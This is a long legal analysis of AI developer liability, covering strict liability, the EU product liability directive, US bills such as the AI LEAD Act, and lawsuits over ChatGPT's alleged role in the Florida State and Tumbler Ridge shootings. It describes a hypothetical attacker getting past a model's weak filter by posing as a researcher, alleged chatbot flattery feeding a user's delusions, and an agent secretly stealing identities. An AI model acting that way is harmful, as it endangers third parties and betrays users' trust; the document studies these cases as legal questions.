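|---|---|
| A high degree of risk | Disputed, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes for a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, no for most errors |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Probably, since users keep defeating the best available safeguards |
| Not a matter of common usage | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them |
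| Inappropriate to the place | Little help, because the danger does not depend on where the servers are |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to show for a model with thousands of useful applications |

The Third Restatement, the newest version, reduces this to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage, according to the text in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*.

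The phrase about everyone taking care is a serious obstacle in Ruiz's case, because there would have been no attack if Dunn, a criminal, had behaved reasonably. The test suits an agent that causes a disaster on its own much better than a model that someone misuses. Courts have also declined to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous. Weil answers in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers can build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. That is a good reason to hold developers to a higher standard, but it also suggests that care can reduce the risk, which favours negligence.

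Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage at present because it takes enormous computing power. A court could instead compare AI with electricity, which few companies supply and nearly everyone uses. Shavell (2024), from Harvard Law School, would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He considers it a serious policy mistake because it exempts dangerous activities from strict liability merely for being common.

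Courts may also hesitate to treat a model as an activity. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 decision in which a federal court in Nebraska held that the doctrine applies to activities, not products. The ARCH Act would settle both this question and the one about common usage in advance by statute.

### Whether negligence law asks enough of developers

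Weil's main argument is that negligence cases examine too little of what a defendant did. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all.

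Suppose a developer follows the best known practices, but its model still has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The developer expects to earn $60 million from the release. Under a negligence rule, it releases the model if it expects courts to accept best practices as sufficient care. Under strict liability, it waits if it has enough assets to pay for the disaster. If it expected to earn $300 million, it would release the model under either rule.

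Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He is right that the decision to release a product can itself be negligent. But *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, and a plaintiff would find it much harder to prove that nobody should use a model that millions of people use safely.

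Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that strict liability would also spare juries from judging new safety research. He teaches law at Duke and was responding to the July intrusions by OpenAI's agents. He compares advanced AI to dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the blaster is. His version might make the company hosting a model and its user jointly liable, while the ARCH Act exempts both if they are independent of the developer. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm rather than financial loss or stolen data.

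### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while earning only part of the benefit. Imagine a free medical chatbot that gives 50 million consultations a year. It is as careful as a good doctor, but one consultation in 500,000 ends in a reasonable misdiagnosis that kills the patient:

50,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 100 deaths.

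The ARCH Act's high threshold deals with many of Ramakrishnan's examples, such as the novice who robs one digital wallet. But the act adds up deaths over a year, so a widely used chatbot's scattered fatal errors can count as catastrophic harm even if the chatbot saved 5,000 other patients. The developer might respond by making it refuse difficult questions. Counting only deaths from the same failure would keep most of the protection against repeated disasters without treating scattered errors as a catastrophe.

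Weil thinks fears that strict liability would hurt innovation are overstated, because customers will pay higher prices for a model whose benefits exceed its risks. This argument is weaker for a free chatbot, or for benefits that go to people who never use the model. He and Shavell would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a chatbot answers a risky question, because the developer would receive the money either way and would still be liable for a death. A subsidy for particular useful answers could work in principle, but someone would have to decide which answers deserved it.

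### Narrower bills that legislators have introduced

Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, has no 100-death threshold. Plaintiffs would have to show that the model's conduct would be a tort if a human had done the same thing, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then be liable without proof of carelessness. If a user asked an agent to start a business and it secretly stole people's identities, the victims could sue the developer under this rule. Ruiz could not, because Dunn intended the attack.

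New York's *NY A08833* (BillTrack50, 2025) would make developers of large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using them. The bill was in committee in January 2026. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would set liability standards for developers and deployers, and its statement of intent describes AI systems as potentially "inherently dangerous".

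## Product liability in Europe and Congress: rules without a harm threshold

The ARCH Act leaves victims of a disaster that kills 99 people to rely on existing law, which is about to become more favorable to them in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness, whether the product injures one person or causes a catastrophe. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A frontier model already on sale could therefore come under the new rules at its next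 major update.

A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a similar claim in federal court. Both texts define harm to establish what victims can be compensated for, so a broader definition costs developers more.

### Products, defects and damage under the EU directive

American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it through the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If the developer is based outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or authorized representative.

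However, the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, which excludes the content of e-books and media files. Suppose Marek, who lives in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, asks Corvane's chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. It tells her to pour in two cleaning products, one after the other, and the gas they give off scars her lungs. Corvane would argue that it only supplied information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

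Marek would answer that the newspaper only published a columnist's advice, while Corvane's software generated the advice itself. The preamble's statement that software can cause damage "through its execution" supports her. She seems to have the better argument, but courts might not accept it, and liability for a great many injuries from chatbots could depend on whether they do.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to learn after release, and mandatory safety rules. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Corvane could not avoid liability by adding a line under every answer saying that the chatbot makes mistakes. Releasing a safer model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

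Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss or property used only for work. Companies cannot claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

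The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500 and let countries cap what a manufacturer paid for deaths and injuries from identical items. The new directive removes both limits. Countries may not add stricter or looser rules of their own, so none could give developers an Illinois-style shield against these claims. They could still adopt strict liability on grounds other than a defect, as some have for genetically engineered organisms.

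### Disclosure and the presumptions

Marek still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order Corvane to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of household chemical advice. The court can restrict access to trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- Corvane fails to disclose relevant evidence;
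- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Marek only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. Corvane can rebut any of these presumptions.

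Corvane can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This "development risk" defense would fail for the weak hacking filter, since Corvane's own testers found the weakness. It is more likely to succeed for behavior that nobody knew how to test for. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defense. Countries may remove the defense for particular kinds of product.

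If Dunn had attacked a European water utility, his crime would not have reduced Corvane's liability, because a third party's act does not excuse the maker of a defective product. The harder step for a victim like Ruiz would be proving that the model was defective. The directive's examples of foreseeable misuse involve distracted machine operators and children, not saboteurs. It also mentions someone who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability, and Ruiz would argue that Dunn did this by posing as a researcher. Corvane would reply that Dunn never broke into the model and only asked it for something.

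### Who pays for free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a university publishes a free model on a public repository, and a company, Ostrey, builds it into a paid app that reminds patients to take their medicine. The model doubles a dose and a patient collapses. Ostrey must compensate the patient in full. The university owes the patient nothing, and the directive gives Ostrey no right to recover the money from the university. If Ostrey had instead used a commercial model from another company, Corvane, and the defect lay in that model, the patient could have claimed the full amount from either company.

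This rule gives Ostrey a reason to test free software before selling it. But if the patient downloads the university's model directly, nobody is liable under the directive.

The exclusion may not protect a company that releases model weights for free. Supply can be commercial even when the price is zero, and software supplied in exchange for personal data is generally covered by the directive. The directive does not specify whether publishing weights to attract customers to a paid cloud service is commercial. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may freely use and modify. A model may not fit that description if its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code secret, or bans certain uses.

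### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were behind schedule at midyear. The first country adopted its law around New Year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By June, Jones Day counted Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania among the countries that had published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia and France were still preparing, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

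The delay matters to victims because a person usually cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, Marek would need a judge willing to interpret the old law in line with the new directive. If that failed, she might have to sue the government over the delay.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss, whom the product directive excludes, therefore have to rely on national law without that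 help.

In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies behind an AI product. A week later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

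### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court. A developer would be liable if one of the following caused the harm:

- it designed the system carelessly;
- it gave careless instructions or warnings;
- it broke an express promise about the system;
- it supplied a system with a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if it had taken all possible care.

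Victims who sue for careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If Marek lived in Ohio, she might point to a version of the chatbot that checks chemical combinations before answering. The bill does not attach this requirement to the fourth claim, for a "defective condition", so she could try to avoid it by suing on that claim instead. But the bill never defines the term, and a judge might require an alternative design anyway.

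The bill's definition of harm is much wider than Europe's because it includes financial and reputational injury. The bakery in Dunn's attack lost income, so it suffered harm under the bill. But the bill does not list companies among those who can sue, even though its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The baker could probably sue only if she owned the shop in her own name.

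Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused an AI system would be liable as if it were the developer. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the claim against the deployer when the developer is in the case and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay. This protects victims, but the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes. Under a literal reading, someone who uses a chatbot at home could owe damages for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

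Dunn would be a deployer too, and that could reduce what Ruiz recovers from Corvane. The bill makes developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If Ruiz's injuries are worth $500,000 and a jury attributes 80 percent of the harm to Dunn, Corvane could argue that it owes only $100,000. The EU directive would make Corvane pay the full $500,000 if the model was defective.

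The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as cosponsor, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (US Senate, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, 2025). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so another senator would have to lead any new attempt.

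### Two newer drafts

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm from developers' AI agents. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft might not help Ruiz, because Dunn ran the harmful software himself. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

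The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the group's other model bill for states, covers general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they ran without human control. For these models, the state's ordinary product liability law applies to injuries of any size.

This bill applies to Corvane's weak filter more directly than the others. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaking, how well the developer tested it, and whether a person could have stopped it in time. The bill also treats a model's outputs as part of the product, which would defeat the argument that Marek received only information. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could count missing records against them.

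The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that liability falls only on frontier developers, not on startups. But the bill also makes distributors and deployers liable if their conduct contributed to the harm, with no exception for small companies. A startup that carelessly built Corvane's model into an app could therefore owe a victim full damages and then have to recover Corvane's share from Corvane.

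### One injury with and without a threshold

Marek is one person with damaged lungs. The table assumes in each case that the text is in force where she lives.

| Text | What it does for Marek |
|---|---|
| EU directive | Gives her a claim without proof of carelessness, if the chatbot's answer is not mere information |
| AI LEAD Act | Gives her a federal claim for careless design, poor warnings or a defect |
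| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Lets her use state product liability law, with the answer treated as part of the product |
| California's SB 1047 | Nothing, since this is not a critical harm and victims could not sue under the bill |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Leaves her existing claims alone, because one injury is too small for the shield |
| ARCH Act | Probably nothing, unless the developer's models seriously injured 500 people within twelve months |

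Without a harm threshold, a developer can be liable regardless of how many people are injured. Suppose Corvane's chatbot gives the same advice to 400 people over a year, each is injured in a separate kitchen accident, and each injury costs €50,000. No single incident is large enough for SB 53, and the total number of injuries is too low for the ARCH Act. Under the EU directive, Corvane could owe 400 × €50,000 = €20 million, and it has a reason to fix the fault after the first accident.

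But the directive can also exclude most of the cost of a very large disaster. Suppose Dunn's attack happened in Europe and caused $600 million in damage: $570 million to the utility's pipes, $26 million to pipes in people's homes, and $4 million from the injuries. The directive would cover only the home pipes and the injuries, which total $30 million, or 5 percent. The utility would have to sue under other national laws.

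Compensation also comes only after the harm, and a developer cannot pay more than it has. If Corvane is worth $10 billion, the threat of a lawsuit is about the same whether its model might cause $10 billion of damage or $100 billion. Duties that apply before release, such as those in SB 1047, are better suited to that problem.

### Whether public information can be defective

None of these three product liability texts exempts publicly available information. Marek could have found a warning about the two cleaners on the web, but that does not make Corvane's advice safer. The warning on the bottles could matter more, because the directive lets a court reduce her compensation if she was careless.

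Public availability could still help a developer indirectly. If an attacker uses a poison recipe that the model copied from a textbook, the AI LEAD Act's test for careless design would require the victims to show that a model that refused the request would have reduced the risk. That is difficult to show if the attacker already owned the book. Under the EU directive, the developer could also argue that a copied page is information and therefore not a product. That argument is stronger here than in Marek's case because the model did little more than the newspaper did.

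The AI LEAD Act also excuses developers from warning about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. This is narrower than an exemption for public information, because it applies only to claims about warnings and because a danger described only in a chemistry journal is public but not obvious. The bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

### Industry's objections

Stanciuc's report quotes a Green member of the European Parliament responding to the usual objection that liability will slow innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Hawley made a similar comparison with a defective toy car. These comparisons are only partly fair, because a charger has one function, while a chatbot's developer can limit its liability by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions.

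Bria AI, which develops AI models, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, and the company's strategy chief argued that families and businesses will trust AI only if it has "real rules of the road", according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill's approach to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that favors limited regulation.

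A more technical objection is that AI systems keep changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data, which makes it hard to identify a fixed design. The EU directive addresses this by keeping manufacturers liable for software and updates within their control. The AI LEAD Act counts unexpected skills and behaviors as part of the design, but several of its tests apply to the system as it was at the time of sale or distribution. That date is easy to establish for a downloaded model but much harder for a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks.

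Developers' strongest objection is to the AI LEAD Act's retroactive clause. A company cannot take more care in a release it has already made, so liability for past harm compensates victims without making that release any safer. The bill's definition of AI is also broad enough to cover a small firm's scheduling software. The EU directive is broad too, but it lets companies that use components from the smallest software makers agree not to recover compensation from those makers.

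## Lawsuits in which the developer says the information was already public

After two violent attacks by people who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI said the chatbot had only supplied public information. This argument resembles the exemptions for publicly available information in state laws on frontier models, but those exemptions will not decide the lawsuits because the attacks are too small to meet any state's definition of critical harm or catastrophic risk. The victims therefore depend on ordinary tort law, where OpenAI's argument mainly concerns causation. It succeeds only if the particular user would have found and used the information without the chatbot.

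### Las Vegas and Florida State University

On January 1, 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI made this statement to reporters rather than in court, so it did not have to explain what legal difference it made that the information was public.

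OpenAI gave the same answer about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and seriously injured five. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. When Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI a year later, a company spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI repeated the statement almost word for word and denied that ChatGPT had encouraged illegal or harmful activity, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

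Joshi's case rests on more than facts that Ikner could have looked up. She alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that over several months ChatGPT's replies flattered Ikner, fed his delusions and supported his belief that he was rational. She also alleges that the chats revealed his loneliness, his interest in past school shootings and where he studied, but that OpenAI's system never sent them to a human reviewer. She accuses OpenAI of negligence and Ikner of battery and wrongful death, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed in the same federal court, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first such suit by any state.

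OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the Florida State suits. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motions appear to be pending as of early December 2026.

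Information can be true without being public, as when a fact sits in an archive that nobody reads, and false information can be widely available online. The truth of the information matters most to the free speech argument, and its public availability matters most to causation.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The attack, which included a shooting at a secondary school, injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police and decided not to. She later opened a second account.

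Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in a California federal court in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's government filed its own suit later that month. The province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chats (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

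OpenAI first argued that these suits belong in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police, in a motion filed weeks before an unredacted version appeared on December 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Its reported defence is not that the information was public.

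OpenAI argues that it has no duty comparable to the one California imposes on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI has a point, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But its employees had singled out this user and discussed calling the police, so the size of its user base is a weaker excuse here than it would be for an account nobody had looked at. The plaintiffs may find it harder to show that the user had threatened an identifiable person.

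Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) lists OpenAI's other arguments. The company says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and urged her over 500 times to get professional help. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. The figures help OpenAI show that its filters often worked, but they also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals gave the company reason to look at the account.

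In the only significant ruling so far, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to seal the chats quoted in the court filings, partly because the media had already published many of them. She allowed the parties to redact references to third parties and specific guidance on making weapons. If she accepts OpenAI's argument about where the suits belong, she may never have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

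### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

Courts faced similar questions about books long before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it.

In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers physical objects, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the book's ideas and expression. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of everything it publishes. The judges feared that liability would deter people from writing about any activity that might hurt someone, and gave the examples "How to cut trees; How to keep bees?" *How does the First Amendment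 govern liability for AI*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, applies this concern to today's chatbot cases and cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers.

*Winter* gives OpenAI only limited support. Putnam distributed text by other people, while a developer's model composes each answer, so the developer looks more like an author. The court did not decide whether the authors were liable. A chatbot also has features of both the book and aeronautical charts, which the court distinguished from the book. Other courts had treated the charts as products because pilots use them as tools, and the *Winter* court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

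The second precedent concerns *Hit Man*, a book of accurate instructions for criminals that Paladin Enterprises sold by mail order. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered three people in Maryland after consulting it. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it had helped Perry and had intended criminals to use the book.

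In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The Constitution protects abstract advocacy of crime unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The court ruled that this protection does not extend to someone who gives detailed instructions intending to help people commit murder. It added that the First Amendment may prevent liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse its information. Paladin settled before trial.

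*Rice* is the closest precedent for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting as well as negligence. But OpenAI will not make the concessions Paladin made, and it is hard to argue that a company that trains its model to refuse violent requests wants murderers as customers. The alleged "conscious decision" was not to call the police, which differs from deciding to help the attacker. *Rice* also counts against one crude version of the public-information argument, since the fact that anyone could buy *Hit Man* did not protect the company that sold it.

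### What the Garcia ruling decided

The leading ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. She sued the developer for negligence, product liability and wrongful death, among other claims. According to *Free speech or culpable conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, relying on decisions that had protected media companies from tort suits over what they published.

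On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

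The decision was narrower than a ruling that chatbot output is never speech, a difference that headlines often missed. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged immediate review of the decision. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued against FIRE's position, saying that a model has no intention to express anything and that the court needed more facts before deciding. The second argument was more persuasive at such an early stage. The first is incomplete because readers may have a right to receive information even if no human wrote it.

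Judge Conway also allowed the product liability claims to go ahead, but only for defects in the app itself, such as weak age checks, and not for the ideas or expression in the conversations. In Joshi's case, that distinction would favour her allegation that OpenAI built no adequate way to send dangerous chats to a human, but it would favour OpenAI where she objects to the content of a factual answer. Many complaints involve both design and content, since a system's tendency to keep agreeing with a delusional user is part of its design but can be seen only in what it writes.

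The parties later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The Florida State cases are before a judge in a different federal district, who may disagree with Judge Conway.

### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum from most suits over its users' posts, but it does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

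Joshi's *Complaint* anticipates this defence. It replies that ChatGPT reasons and analyzes instead of passively storing what others have posted, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses for training. The first reply is better because ChatGPT generated the particular answer that Ikner received, even though other people wrote most of what a language model learns from.

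Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to such answers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A developer probably does so if its model writes a new set of instructions, but if the model copies a paragraph from a web page and links to it, the developer looks more like a search engine, which Section 230 ordinarily protects. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content, but the Court decided that case without ruling on the point.

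A developer's Section 230 defence may be strongest in the same cases as its argument that the information was already public, because in both it wants to show that the model added nothing. A First Amendment defence is harder to combine with these, because the developer would be calling the answer someone else's information for one purpose and protected expression for another. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, and the developer could rely on its users' right to receive information instead of its own right to speak, but a judge would probably press it on the contradiction.

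Section 230 may not cover a failure to warn either. In *Doe v. Internet Brands*, a 2016 case, the company that owned a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to assault. A federal appeals court let a victim sue the company for not warning her, because her claim did not treat it as a publisher. California's federal courts have to follow that decision, so it could help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, though they would still have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty.

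### Whether this user would have found it anyway

If a case survives these defences, the plaintiff has to prove causation. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, doubts that the attack depended on ChatGPT's answers. Whether it did is the right question, but the fact that the information was public does not settle it.

Return to Dunn's attack on the water utility, and suppose that similar software had been in a public code repository all along. If Corvane had fixed the filter, the model would have refused, and Dunn would have had to keep looking, find the repository and get the software to run, although he cannot program. Say that he had an 80 percent chance of persisting, a 70 percent chance of finding the repository if he did, and an 80 percent chance of getting the software to work once he had it. His chance of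 succeeding without the model was

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448.

There is thus a 55.2 percent chance that the attack would not have happened, so Ruiz narrowly proves causation, even though Dunn would probably have got through each step once he reached it. If he were a trained programmer with a 95 percent chance at the last step, the chance that the attack would have happened anyway would be 53.2 percent, and Corvane would win even though the repository would be no more public.

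Juries will have to rely on the attacker's search history, his skills, how he reacted to earlier refusals and whether he used other tools, rather than on such precise numbers. Corvane's case is strong if he had already opened a page with the same information, while Ruiz's is strong if he had given up on earlier plans when they became tedious. This evidence may be the most important in the case, which is one reason access to chat logs matters so much to both sides.

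The effort needed to find information matters most when the information is scattered or technical. Much of the factual material in Joshi's complaint is the kind an ordinary search would return quickly, so a claim based on that material alone looks weak.

Joshi could argue that even a short delay would have saved her husband. Chabba lived in South Carolina and was on campus for his work with a food-service company, so he might not have been there on another day. Courts usually reject this kind of argument. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram, and the court treated it as a coincidence that the tram's speed had put it under the tree at that moment. A delay would matter more if Joshi could show that it would have led Ikner to give up or given someone time to stop him.

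Personalized help weakens the developer's argument because a web page cannot tell a beginner how to fix the error he is getting. If Dunn needed 30 rounds of corrections to make the software work, Corvane has to show that Dunn would have found a substitute for the corrections as well as for the code. A friend or another chatbot might have provided those corrections, but the public repository would not have. Joshi similarly alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner "particularized information" for his plan. That allegation will help her less the more generic the answers turn out to be.

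### Encouragement and silence

Public availability is not a defense to a claim that a chatbot encouraged an attack. Every fact Ikner received might have been in a library, but he would not have found months of reassurance there that his thinking was sound. If a jury finds that such reassurance led him from fantasizing about an attack to deciding on one, OpenAI cannot defeat causation by showing that the information was public.

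Claims based on encouragement are difficult to prove for other reasons. Someone who talks to a chatbot for months about violence may already have made up his mind, and a jury would have to decide what he would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI also has a better free-speech argument against these claims, because general encouragement is closer than instructions are to the advocacy that *Rice* left protected. A plaintiff who relies on instructions weakens that argument but has more trouble proving causation.

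A claim for failure to warn depends even less on where the attacker got information. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must show that if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, officers would probably have acted, and that their action would have prevented the shooting almost eight months later. OpenAI could reply that the police might have found no grounds to intervene. That is a serious objection, but it applies equally whether the attacker asked about secret or public information.

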